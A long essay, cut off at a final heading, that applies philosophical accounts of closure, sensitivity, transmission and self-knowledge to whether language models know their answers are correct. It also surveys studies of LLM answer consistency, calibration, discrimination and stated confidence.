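A user who asks several questions about one situation needs consistent answers. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 cases about matters such as schedules and access rules. For each case, models had to say whether each of several related claims followed from the stated facts, conflicted with them or was left open. The team then added a logic program that detected contradictions between the answers and prompted the model to revise them. The share of answer sets without contradictions rose from 56 to 94 per cent.

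The models didn't achieve this by saying "unknown" more often, and their accuracy on single questions changed little. High accuracy on separate questions is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers agree with one another. All the models were open, including DeepSeek-R1, so the 56 per cent figure may not apply to today's leading systems.

There is better evidence on whether current models give consistent answers when a user repeats a question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked several models 270 questions ten times each. By a fairly lenient standard, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97 per cent of them and Claude 4.7 on 92.2 per cent. But two of Claude's answers contradicted each other even though both were rated highly for quality. One said that HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, while the other said that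 it guarantees only encryption.

A model's answers can be consistent and still false. When leading models missed an LSAT question, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. A model can also remove a contradiction by dropping a true claim instead of the false one, as Llama-3 would if it stopped answering that platypuses are mammals. *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) found that models didn't distinguish core knowledge from peripheral details when they revised their claims about scientific situations.

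### Training on the consequences

Developers can also write out the consequences of a fact and train a model on them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) has the model itself generate statements that a trusted text implies or contradicts, and uses them as training material. The aim is that when the model assigns high probability to some claims, it also assigns high probability to whatever follows from them. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both directions, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

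These methods may add facts without improving inference. Chaudhry and colleagues found that training on added consequences did not help with a second set of facts whose consequences they had not written out, although their trained reasoning did carry over to that set. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal workings of models that had overcome the reversal curse through related training methods. They found little sign of a single stored fact that worked in both directions. The models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" separately.

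### How much consistency knowledge requires

Fierro and colleagues take their demand for full consistency from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argued that nobody can hold a belief without holding others related to it. For example, nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without some belief about what a prime is. This is plausible, but it supports requiring some related beliefs, not every belief that follows.

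People often know two things and fail to combine them. Someone may know that a friend was born on 1 May, and that 1 May is a public holiday in France, and still plan a birthday shopping trip to Paris. We wouldn't say they had forgotten the friend's birthday. Similarly, a model's failure on a two-step question is weak evidence that it doesn't know the separate facts.

A direct contradiction is more serious. If a person says the garden is in Okayama and a minute later, with no new information, says it is in Tokyo, it is doubtful that they believe either claim. The same goes for a model, and on most accounts knowledge requires belief.

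Failed reversals are closer to the missed holiday. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a model as knowing a fact only if it usually answers both direct and reversed questions about it correctly. One of the paper's examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fan might say at once where Oasis first played, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band started at the Boardwalk. By the paper's standard, the fan doesn't know the fact, but most people would say she knows where Oasis first played.

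The useful-prediction definition avoids such verdicts by counting only relevant consequences, but someone has to decide which consequences are relevant. If a model places the garden in Okayama, a traveller also needs it to reject a ticket to Tokyo, while a pupil may need only the name of the city. So the evaluator's purposes can matter here too, even if one thinks they don't affect which alternatives a model must rule out.

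### When a model does draw the conclusion

A model's failure to draw a consequence of its own answers counts at most against the simplest version of closure, which the same failure in people had already refuted. Only a model that does draw the consequence could be a counterexample to the version philosophers defend.

Even when a model accepts both p and q, it may not believe q because of p. A model trained on a list of consequences could have learned each one separately, and then the closure principle doesn't apply. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18 per cent of two-step questions after answering both parts correctly. It also found that models sometimes got the final answer right without getting both parts right.

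Written reasoning makes the basis of a model's conclusion easier to investigate, because a tester can replace p with a different claim in the written steps and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose model B passes such tests and writes that the garden is in Okayama, so the texts placing it there are not all wrong. Dretske could agree that the inference is valid, that its conclusion is true and that the model believes the conclusion because of the premise. He would still deny that the model knows the texts are free of a shared error, and Stine would still say that it can know this. Better reasoning will make models reach such conclusions more often without settling the disagreement.

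## From an answer to the claim that the answer is correct

Model B says that the Ikeda garden is in Okayama. The user asks "Is that right?", and B replies "Yes, that's correct". Suppose B knows where the garden is. Whether it also knows that its answer is correct depends on which of at least three claims the reply expresses.

### Three readings of "that's correct"

- **The right-answer claim: "Okayama" is the right answer.** The user asked where the garden is, so this is true if and only if the garden is in Okayama. It is p in other words.
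- **The answered-correctly claim: I answered "Okayama", and the garden is there.** This adds to p a fact that B can read in the conversation.
- **The no-mistake claim: I have not wrongly answered "Okayama".** This is false only if B gave that answer and the garden is somewhere else. It would be true even if B had said nothing.

Once B has answered "Okayama", the three claims are either all true or all false. But they could have been false in different ways, and sensitivity depends on what would have happened if a claim had been false.

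If the right-answer claim were false, the garden would be in another city, such as Kyoto. The training text would have placed it there, and B would have called "Kyoto" the right answer. The answered-correctly claim would be false if the garden were elsewhere or if B had given another answer. B would not have said that it had correctly answered "Okayama" in either case, so both claims are sensitive.

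The no-mistake claim is false only if B has answered "Okayama" and the garden is elsewhere. To test the claim, we have to imagine such a case, for example one in which all the texts share an error. B would still infer from its answer that it had made no mistake, and would tell the user so, which makes the claim insensitive. On Nozick's theory, B can know where the garden is but can't learn by this inference that it hasn't made a mistake about it.

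The three claims are either all safe or all unsafe. B's denial of a mistake would be false only if B said "Okayama" while the garden was elsewhere. If that could not easily have happened, B could not easily have been wrong in denying a mistake. The broader version of safety also considers other questions the user could easily have asked. Model A fails it on all three claims, because if asked about the Mito garden, it would answer "Okayama", call that answer right and deny any mistake.

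### Whether anyone can know that they are not mistaken

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel concludes from this result that knowledge doesn't require sensitivity. Salerno quotes his example in *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*. You see your friend Omar in shiny white shoes and ask whether they are new. Omar, who is honest, says he bought them yesterday. Vogel thinks you know that Omar has new shoes, and also know that your belief about them is true, or at least not false. But if you had been wrong about the shoes, you would still have thought that you weren't. If knowledge required sensitivity, people could never know that they were not mistaken about something.

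Ernest Sosa raises the same objection. He thinks an attentive person who believes p, and believes that she isn't wrong about p, will normally know both or neither. He uses this to argue for replacing sensitivity with safety, which he also recommends in *Replies to My Critics* (2010) as a better answer to sceptics.

Salerno and Kelly Becker defend sensitivity by disputing which proposition you know. Salerno argues that someone who says "I'm not mistaken about Omar's shoes" implies that she has a belief about them. The no-mistake claim doesn't imply this, since it is true of everyone who has never heard of Omar. He concludes that the ordinary remark expresses the answered-correctly claim, which is sensitive.

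That seems right about the ordinary meaning of "that's correct", but it is awkward for sensitivity theorists. The claim that B answered correctly entails that B didn't answer wrongly, so the first claim ought to be harder to know. Melchior (2015), in *The heterogeneity problem for sensitivity accounts*, points out that on their theory people can know the first without knowing the second. B could know that it answered "Okayama" and was right, but not that it didn't answer wrongly.

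Salerno also questions Vogel's assumption that whoever believes something also believes that they aren't wrong about it. Small children may have beliefs without having any beliefs about their beliefs. Adults who do have such beliefs might also give them up. If you had checked Omar's story with an independent source and the story had been false, the source might well have disagreed, and you would then have stopped thinking you were right. The assumption is even less secure for language models. A model need not give the same assurance after every answer, and one with some internal signal of its errors might reply "I'm not sure" after many of its wrong answers. The no-mistake claim is bound to be insensitive only when the model infers it from the answer.

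Wallbridge (2016), in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, replies that Vogel overlooks the basis of the belief. Because Omar is honest, if you had been wrong about his shoes, you would probably have got the idea from somewhere else, such as a glimpse of him from a distance. You would not have held the belief on its actual basis, so it counts as sensitive. An insensitive belief would have to be more specific, such as the belief that Omar didn't mislead you just now. But it isn't obvious that you know that merely because you believed him. You might need to see his bank statement or the shoe shop's security footage. Wallbridge concludes that Vogel's objection is only the familiar complaint that sensitivity conflicts with closure.

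This reply works only if a mistake would probably have come from another source. Melchior answered it with a version of the story set on Robinson Crusoe's island, where Crusoe's companion has nobody else to ask about Crusoe's shoes. A model that can't search is in the companion's position, because if it had wrongly answered "Okayama", that answer would still have come from its weights.

The newest reply, Becker's *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, applies the test to a person's reasons instead of their beliefs. Your reason for thinking that you aren't wrong about the shoes is that Omar isn't lying or mistaken. Your reason for believing this about Omar is that he is trustworthy, and your reason for thinking him trustworthy is your past experience with him. Becker requires that each reason would not have held if the claim it directly supports had been false. He doesn't require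 that your past experience would have been different if you had been wrong about the shoes.

This is possible because a chain of true "if" statements can lead to a false one. If Becker wore red braces, his outfit would look funny, and if he were a fireman, he would wear red braces. But if he were a fireman, his outfit would not look funny, because the rest of the uniform would match. Becker admits that some readers will dispute how he applies this to Omar. He thinks, for instance, that Omar would have been untrustworthy if he had said something false, but trustworthy if you had been taken in. If Becker is right, B could know that it has made no mistake, but its reasons would have to concern the quality of its sources. On the more demanding version of his account, repeating that the garden is in Okayama isn't enough.

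### What an answer is evidence for

Closure doesn't specify how someone who infers q from p comes to know q. Under the stronger principle of transmission, they come to know it through the inference itself.

Evidence for a premise often transmits to the conclusion drawn from it. A doctor who learns that Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools has reason to believe that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose, and so that he will soon die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) contrasts this with the case of indistinguishable twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. Her looks can't support that inference, because you needed some other reason to rule out Jocelyn before you could take her for Jessica. Reading the name in her passport would have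 supported it. So whether evidence transmits depends on the evidence as well as the argument.

An example with numbers shows why a model's answer can't transmit to the no-mistake claim. Suppose that before the model answers, you give the garden a probability of 0.5 of being in Okayama. From tests, you expect the model to say "Okayama" with probability 0.9 if the garden is there and 0.1 if it isn't. In 100 cases like this, you would expect the following:

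| | Model says "Okayama" | Model says something else |
|---|---|---|
| Garden is in Okayama | 45 | 5 |
| Garden is elsewhere | 5 | 45 |

The model wrongly says "Okayama" in 5 of the 100 cases, so the no-mistake claim has a probability of 0.95 before the model answers. Once the model says "Okayama", only the 50 cases in the left-hand column remain. The garden is in Okayama in 45 of them, so the probability of p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The no-mistake claim is true in the same 45 of the 50, so its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

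Let E be the model's saying "Okayama" and N the no-mistake claim. Then:

P(p given E) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

P(N) = 1 − P(E and not-p) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

P(N given E) = 1 − P(not-p given E) = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

The fall is P(not-p given E) × P(not-E), which here is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It is greater than zero whenever the model could have been wrong in saying "Okayama" and could have said something else. The model can make the mistake of wrongly saying "Okayama" only if it gives that answer, so giving it makes that particular mistake more likely.

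White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, applies this kind of reasoning to perception. He argues that the way something looks can justify a belief only if you have independent justification for rejecting the possibilities in which it would look that way and the belief would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* sets out the general proof, which assumes that evidence for a claim must raise the claim's probability. Given that assumption, a model's answer cannot be evidence that the answer is not a mistake.

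This is compatible with closure. N's probability started at 0.95, higher than the 0.90 that p reached after the answer. Whenever an answer lowers N's probability, N must have started out more probable than p ends up, because p entails N and so can never be more probable than N. If 0.90 is enough to justify believing p, then 0.95 was enough to justify believing N before the answer. That support came from the tests behind your estimates and your view of where the garden might be, so it didn't depend on the answer.

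The 0.95 is partly less impressive than it looks, since in 45 of the 100 cases the garden is elsewhere and N is true only because the model says something else. If the model tossed a coin to decide whether to say "Okayama", N would still have a probability of 0.75 before it answered. A more useful figure is the probability that the model is right if it says "Okayama". This is 0.90 both before and after it answers, so you learn nothing new from its answer about how far to trust such answers. The calculation also measures support, not knowledge. Many philosophers deny that people know their lottery tickets will lose, though the probability of losing is far above 0.95.

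Even if the inference requires prior support for N, it could still add more, since people can have two independent reasons for the same belief. Alspector-Kelly therefore prefers another explanation of why transmission fails, one that critics of closure can also accept. Someone who plans to infer "no mistake" from whatever the model outputs can work out in advance that they will reach this conclusion whether or not the model is right, so it is hard to see how they could learn anything by making the inference.

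### A model that certifies itself

If transmission held without exception, people could learn some things far too easily. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, discusses someone who sees that a table looks red and concludes that it is red. The person then infers that it is not a white table under red lights, without ever checking the lamps. Model B would do much the same if it inferred from the garden's location that its training text had not misled it.

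Vogel's story about Roxanne extends the problem from one belief to a source's general reliability. Roxanne sees that her car's fuel gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two facts, as she takes them to be, she infers that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, because every step seems to meet that standard if the gauge is reliable. As Melchior reports, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source without first knowing that it is reliable.

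Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions about gardens and after each one records that it gave a certain answer and that the answer was right. It would give itself a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 even if only 600 of its answers were right, so the record is useless as a measure of accuracy.

Sensitivity explains only part of what is wrong here. A record of claims that the model made no mistake is insensitive, as it should be. But Melchior argues that closely related bootstrapping, which reaches even stronger conclusions, can produce sensitive beliefs. If the model knows each answer, a record of claims that it answered correctly may be sensitive, though nobody would trust either record. In *A generality problem for bootstrapping and sensitivity* (2014), whether such claims are sensitive also depends on how broadly one describes the method.

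Another way to block bootstrapping is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. That knowledge would presumably have to come from another source that can also be wrong. Alspector-Kelly argues that this leads to a regress, which could end only in evidence that can't be wrong, and people have hardly any of that.

James Pryor defends reasoning from ordinary beliefs to the denial of sceptical possibilities. He thinks an argument can give someone a reason to believe its conclusion even though it can't persuade a person who already doubts it. If you doubt whether you have hands, you should also doubt your experience of them, so an argument from that experience won't help you. But your doubt doesn't make the argument bad for everyone else. Critics reply that people who have no such doubts still find the argument suspicious.

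Even if Pryor is right, his view gives little support to a model's claim that its answer is correct. A user who asks "Are you sure?" usually doubts the answer, and an argument that uses the answer as a premise can't properly settle that doubt.

A model might also dismiss evidence that its answer is wrong. Saul Kripke noticed that if p is true, any evidence against p must be misleading. Someone who knows p might then infer that they can ignore any evidence against it. A model that reasoned this way would dismiss a map that put the garden in another city, concluding that the map must be wrong. Alspector-Kelly lists this among the difficulties for those who accept transmission. A supporter of closure can reply that new evidence may destroy knowledge, so a model that knew the answer before seeing the map may no longer know it afterwards.

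### Knowing and knowing that one knows

"Yes, I know that this is correct" adds a claim that doesn't follow from p. The garden was in Okayama long before anyone built a language model, so the fact that it is there can't entail that a model knows it. B therefore can't use closure to get from "the garden is in Okayama" to "I know that the garden is in Okayama". That step needs the KK principle, that anyone who knows p also knows that they know p.

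The principle looks most plausible if people can discover by reflection everything that makes their beliefs count as knowledge. On Goldman's account, they often can't. Sam can recognise Judy without being able to say how he tells her from her twin, and an animal may recognise a predator without having any concept of knowledge. Becker makes a similar point that you can know Omar has new shoes only if he isn't lying or mistaken, but you need not know that he isn't. Similarly, a model's answer may count as knowledge partly because its training text was accurate, even if the model has no information about the text's accuracy.

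Timothy Williamson has a different argument against KK, which also applies to models. Knowing requires a margin for error, so a person who knows p must not be wrong in very similar cases. Suppose a model knows an answer only if it would still answer correctly if any one word of the question were changed. It answers the original question and every such variant correctly. But one of these variants differs by one word from a question the model gets wrong.

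By this standard, the model knows the answer when it reads the original question, but not when it reads the version next to the one it gets wrong, even though it answers that version correctly. If it says "I know" both times, only the first claim is true. The first claim therefore has no margin for error, so by the same standard the model doesn't know that it knows.

Defenders of KK can reject the margin for error or deny that it applies to beliefs about one's own knowledge. If KK is false, a model that knows an answer may still have no right to say "I know it". A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer might still know many of them.

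### What a real check needs

People who ask "Are you sure?" usually want the model to check its answer. Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, defines checking without relying on any theory of knowledge. Someone has checked that p is true if they used a suitable method to find out whether p is true, and the method correctly indicated that it is. A suitable method must be sensitive, meaning it would not have indicated p if p had been false. Melchior doubts that knowledge always requires sensitivity but thinks that checking does. This would explain why Roxanne seems to know so little about her gauge. We judge her procedure as a check because it looks like one, and it could never have exposed a faulty gauge.

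He excludes methods whose verdicts are random or always wrong, and "monotonous" methods, which give the same verdict whatever the facts are. A model uses a monotonous method if it replies "Yes" every time someone asks whether it is sure. To check a source, a person needs another source that doesn't go wrong in the same situations.

The earlier figures show how much this matters. Suppose the model has said "Okayama" and has a 90 per cent chance of being right. You then consult a second source, which agrees. These rates are invented:

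| Second source | Agrees if the answer is right | Agrees if the answer is wrong | Chance that the answer is right, once the source agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, which always says "Yes" | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A similar model trained on much the same text | 98% | 90% | 90.7% |
| A source with separate information | 98% | 2% | 99.8% |

The last two sources confirm right answers equally often, but one repeats wrong answers more often than the other. This accounts for almost all the difference in how strongly each source's agreement supports an answer.

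Asking the same model again can expose an error caused by chance. If the model chooses its words partly at random and printed "Okayama" by an unlucky draw, it will probably answer differently next time. Repeating the question can't expose an error in the weights, which will tend to produce the same answer each time. Rewording the question may expose such an error if it makes the model rely on other information, as when a tester asks model A where the Ikeda lords built their famous garden, without naming the garden. But no rewording would expose an error shared by all the training text.

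A calculator is a better check on arithmetic. If a model says that 47 × 36 is 1,692, a working calculator will show the same number, and if the model had said 1,682, the calculator would have shown a different one. Strictly, we can't ask what a calculator would show if 47 × 36 were not 1,692, because the product could not be anything else. Melchior proposes considering impossible situations as well, but in practice it is enough that the calculator shows a different number when the model's answer is wrong. But it checks only the calculation that someone enters. If the user asked for 47 × 38 and the model misread it as 47 × 36, entering 47 × 36 into the calculator will confirm the wrong answer.

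A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules of logic. If it works properly, it will not accept a proof of a false conclusion from true assumptions, however confident the model was. Acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but rejection may mean only that this attempt at a proof was faulty. Melchior allows for methods with this asymmetry, and this one is sensitive because it would not have accepted a proof of a false theorem. Like the calculator, it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant.

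No such device exists for most facts about gardens. B could consult the garden's official site, or the user could phone the garden. A search that returned ten travel pages would provide weaker evidence than it appeared to if nine of them had copied the tenth.

*Knowing and Checking* (Melchior 2019) distinguishes checking that p is true from checking that a source's statement of p is true. A user who looks at a map can find out where the garden is without learning how the model produced its answer. The map supports the no-mistake claim because it would have shown the garden in another city if B had been wrong, but it is poor evidence that B knew the answer, since B might have guessed. A check can also rule out one alternative but not another. A map of western Japan with no detail for Tokyo could help someone tell whether the garden is in Okayama or Kyoto, but not whether Tokyo has a Koraku-en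 too.

### What the model may say

If people should assert only what they know, and the same rule applies to model B, what B may say about its answer depends on who is right about closure. Suppose B knows the Ikeda garden is in Okayama, answered from its weights alone and checked nothing.

On Nozick's view, B is entitled to say that "Okayama" is the right answer and that this is the answer it gave. If the answer is its only ground, though, B is not entitled to say that it has made no mistake. Critics of closure have to accept odd combinations like this one. The combination may still be useful to a traveller, who learns that B has a definite answer but has not ruled out an error in its sources.

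Someone who keeps closure but rejects transmission will let B deny that it is mistaken if it has independent support for the denial, such as good results on similar questions. Alspector-Kelly raises a difficulty with this kind of support. Good results show that most answers of this kind are right, but B needs a reason to think that this answer isn't one of the exceptions, and statistics alone don't seem to provide one. B must also base its denial on the support it has. If it denies a mistake only because it inferred from "Okayama" that there wasn't one, it may have good evidence for the denial and still not know that it is true. B would do better to cite the test results and let the user judge them.

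Crispin Wright thinks people are entitled to trust certain assumptions without evidence, such as that their senses are reliable, because they could not investigate anything otherwise. B might be similarly entitled to assume that its training text as a whole isn't a hoax. But it wouldn't be entitled in this way to assume that the text contains no ordinary error about one garden, because somebody could investigate that. Wright also suggests that people trust these assumptions without strictly believing them. If so, B should say that it is relying on its sources, not that it knows they are sound.

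If transmission holds in cases like this, B may make all three correctness claims with no further evidence. Barker and Adams (2010), in *Epistemic Closure and Skepticism*, reach a similar result from a theory close to Dretske's. In their example, a boy sees that an animal is a porpoise and infers that it isn't a dolphinfish, though he has no idea what a dolphinfish looks like. They think he knows it isn't a dolphinfish, because the animal could not be a porpoise if it were one. But they deny that he knows it is a porpoise *rather than* a dolphinfish. His mother does know this, because she can tell the two apart. Likewise, B might know that its texts don't share an error without being able to tell good texts from bad ones. It may then truthfully say "I have made no mistake". A user will easily take this to mean that B has looked for one, so B should add that it hasn't.

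Most contextualists hold that what B may say changes during the conversation. While nobody is considering an error in the texts, B may make all three claims. If the user asks whether the texts could all be wrong, the standard for knowledge may rise until B can't truly say that it knows even where the garden is. B can still report that it answered "Okayama" and that it can't check the texts from where it is.

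## How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones

When model B adds "I know that this is correct" to its answer, it has to rule out the possibility that the answer is wrong. It can do that only if it responds differently after right answers than after wrong ones. A model that says "I know" after every answer hasn't ruled out error in any of them. Researchers have measured how much better real models do than this.

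### Calibration without discrimination

In many studies, researchers ask a model how confident it is in each answer and then test its calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

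A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives its confidence as 90 per cent on every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separately reports discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. A model that gave 60 per cent for every right answer and 50 per cent for every wrong one would be badly calibrated but would discriminate perfectly, so a user could find every mistake.

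The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

A developer can fairly easily correct poor calibration without changing the model. If the answers a model gives with 95 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the developer can display 70 per cent instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that such a correction reduced four models' calibration errors from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. The models' AUROCs, which measure discrimination, were only 0.53 to 0.60. This kind of correction can't raise them, because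 it changes the confidence figures but not the ranking of the answers. Discrimination is therefore a better guide than calibration to whether a model can tell when it is right.

### Two systems that say "I know"

Suppose two systems (not the garden models A and B) each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. They differ only in when they add "I know that this is correct". The last row shows a system that always adds it.

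| | "I know" after right answers | "I know" after wrong answers | Share of these claims that are true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 93.4% | 0.675 |
| System B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 99.3% | 0.875 |
| Always "I know" | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 0.5 |

Most of System A's 93.4 per cent comes from the questions being easy, since the system that always claims to know reaches 90 per cent. On harder questions, with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, only 61 per cent of System A's claims to know would be true, compared with 94 per cent of System B's, if each system claimed to know at the same rates as before, both when right and when wrong.

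When both systems answer correctly and say "I know", their records suggest that System A would probably have said the same if its answer had been wrong, and that System B probably would not. System B therefore comes much closer to having a sensitive belief about its own accuracy, and to what Melchior calls checking. Neither system meets Williamson's strict standard of safety if the false claims to know count as nearby cases. The weaker standard, which requires only that a belief be true in the great majority of nearby cases, is too generous here, because even the system that always says "I know" might count as knowing that its answers are correct just because the questions are easy.

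I would say that System B often knows its answers are correct and that System A mostly doesn't, even when both are right.

The drawback is that System B doesn't say "I know" after 180 right answers. It may know many of those answers without being able to tell that it does, as one would expect if the KK principle is false. The totals also don't show which wrong answers came with a claim to know. If all five of System B's false claims are about gardens with similar names, its "I know" is of little use to a travel agent asking about Koraku-en, though it may be reliable enough for a teacher with a general quiz.

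### Asking a model to judge its own answers

The best-known early evidence, from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), was encouraging. The researchers had models with up to 52 billion weights answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, programming and other subjects, then showed each model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to the reply "True". Answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. It judged short answers better when it could see several of its other attempts at the same question. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are ones it rates as plausible.

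Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. A model that has learned to predict its errors in one subject may therefore do little better than chance in another. When the training also included passages, arithmetic and programming, the AUROC rose to 0.75 on the maths problems and 0.85 on the last-word task.

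A model's predictions of whether it will answer correctly seem to carry some information about that particular model, as well as about how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent would give an expected score of 0.1875, and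 five of the 15 models did worse.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time and always gave 90 per cent as its confidence would score 0.09, better than the two winners, without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini was right 82.7 per cent of the time and would have scored about 0.143 by always giving that figure. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But a quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as one about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It is easier for a model to recognise that its answer to such a question is a guess than to find its mistakes among ordinary answers.

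In an experiment on research mathematics, a model's confidence was poorly calibrated but still useful for telling which problems it would settle. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. They later excluded 13, mostly because the conjecture had already been solved or was defectively stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only nine (10.3 per cent), with proofs checked in the programming language Lean. Its AUROC was 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and five of the other 70.

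A mathematician could therefore use the model's confidence to decide which problem to try first, but not to judge whether the attempt is likely to succeed. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on the same argument. The model was also forecasting what it could do, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on questions after burying the evidence they needed. The models stated more than 80 per cent confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers, and less than 50 per cent in only 15. That is a bad record, but it doesn't show how well the models tell right answers from wrong ones, because that also depends on how often they were just as confident in their right answers.

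Models can even be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify an author's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when they were wrong, so double-checking only their least confident answers would have been a poor way to find mistakes. The task is narrow, and the models seem to have relied on the formality of the writing, which was misleading. A misleading clue can both cause a mistake and make the model more confident in it.

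### What models say without being asked

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have only the wording of the answer to go by. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and recorded whether the answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, for an AUROC of 0.56. If we treat an unhedged answer as an implicit claim to know, 89 per cent of the right answers and 75 per cent of the wrong ones carried that claim, which is less separation than System A's.

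The team also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the complete questions, but they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3 against 22.3 per cent). They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in just 5.7 per cent of these answers.

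Sadi and colleagues told the models to be concise and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Both choices may have discouraged hedging, so the same models might do better with other instructions.

### Signals that the model does not report

A model may contain better information about its errors than it puts into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, that stated close to maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time. Their stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but probes of their internal states reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. A possible reason comes from a study the paper cites, which found that the signal that tracks correctness and the signal behind the stated confidence point in unrelated directions inside the models it examined.

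*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested four models. A calibrated confidence score that the researchers calculated for each answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the confidence the models stated. Although stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, it helped to predict when a model would decline to answer.

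Another method, which needs no access to the inside of the model, is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw only one of these dates might have believed it, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

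Semantic entropy, a refinement of this method, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and most methods score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. System A is just below that range and System B is just above it. Many of these results come from models as old as GPT-4.

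Even at the top of that range, a model has to withhold many right answers to become reliable. In the paper's simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to withhold about 28 per cent of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. The loss becomes small only at an AUROC of around 0.95.

The paper therefore proposes an easier goal for models. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. A model could use these phrases accurately without knowing which of its answers are true. But a user who hears "I am confident" will usually take it as a claim about the garden, not about how the model would answer next time.

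### Declining to answer

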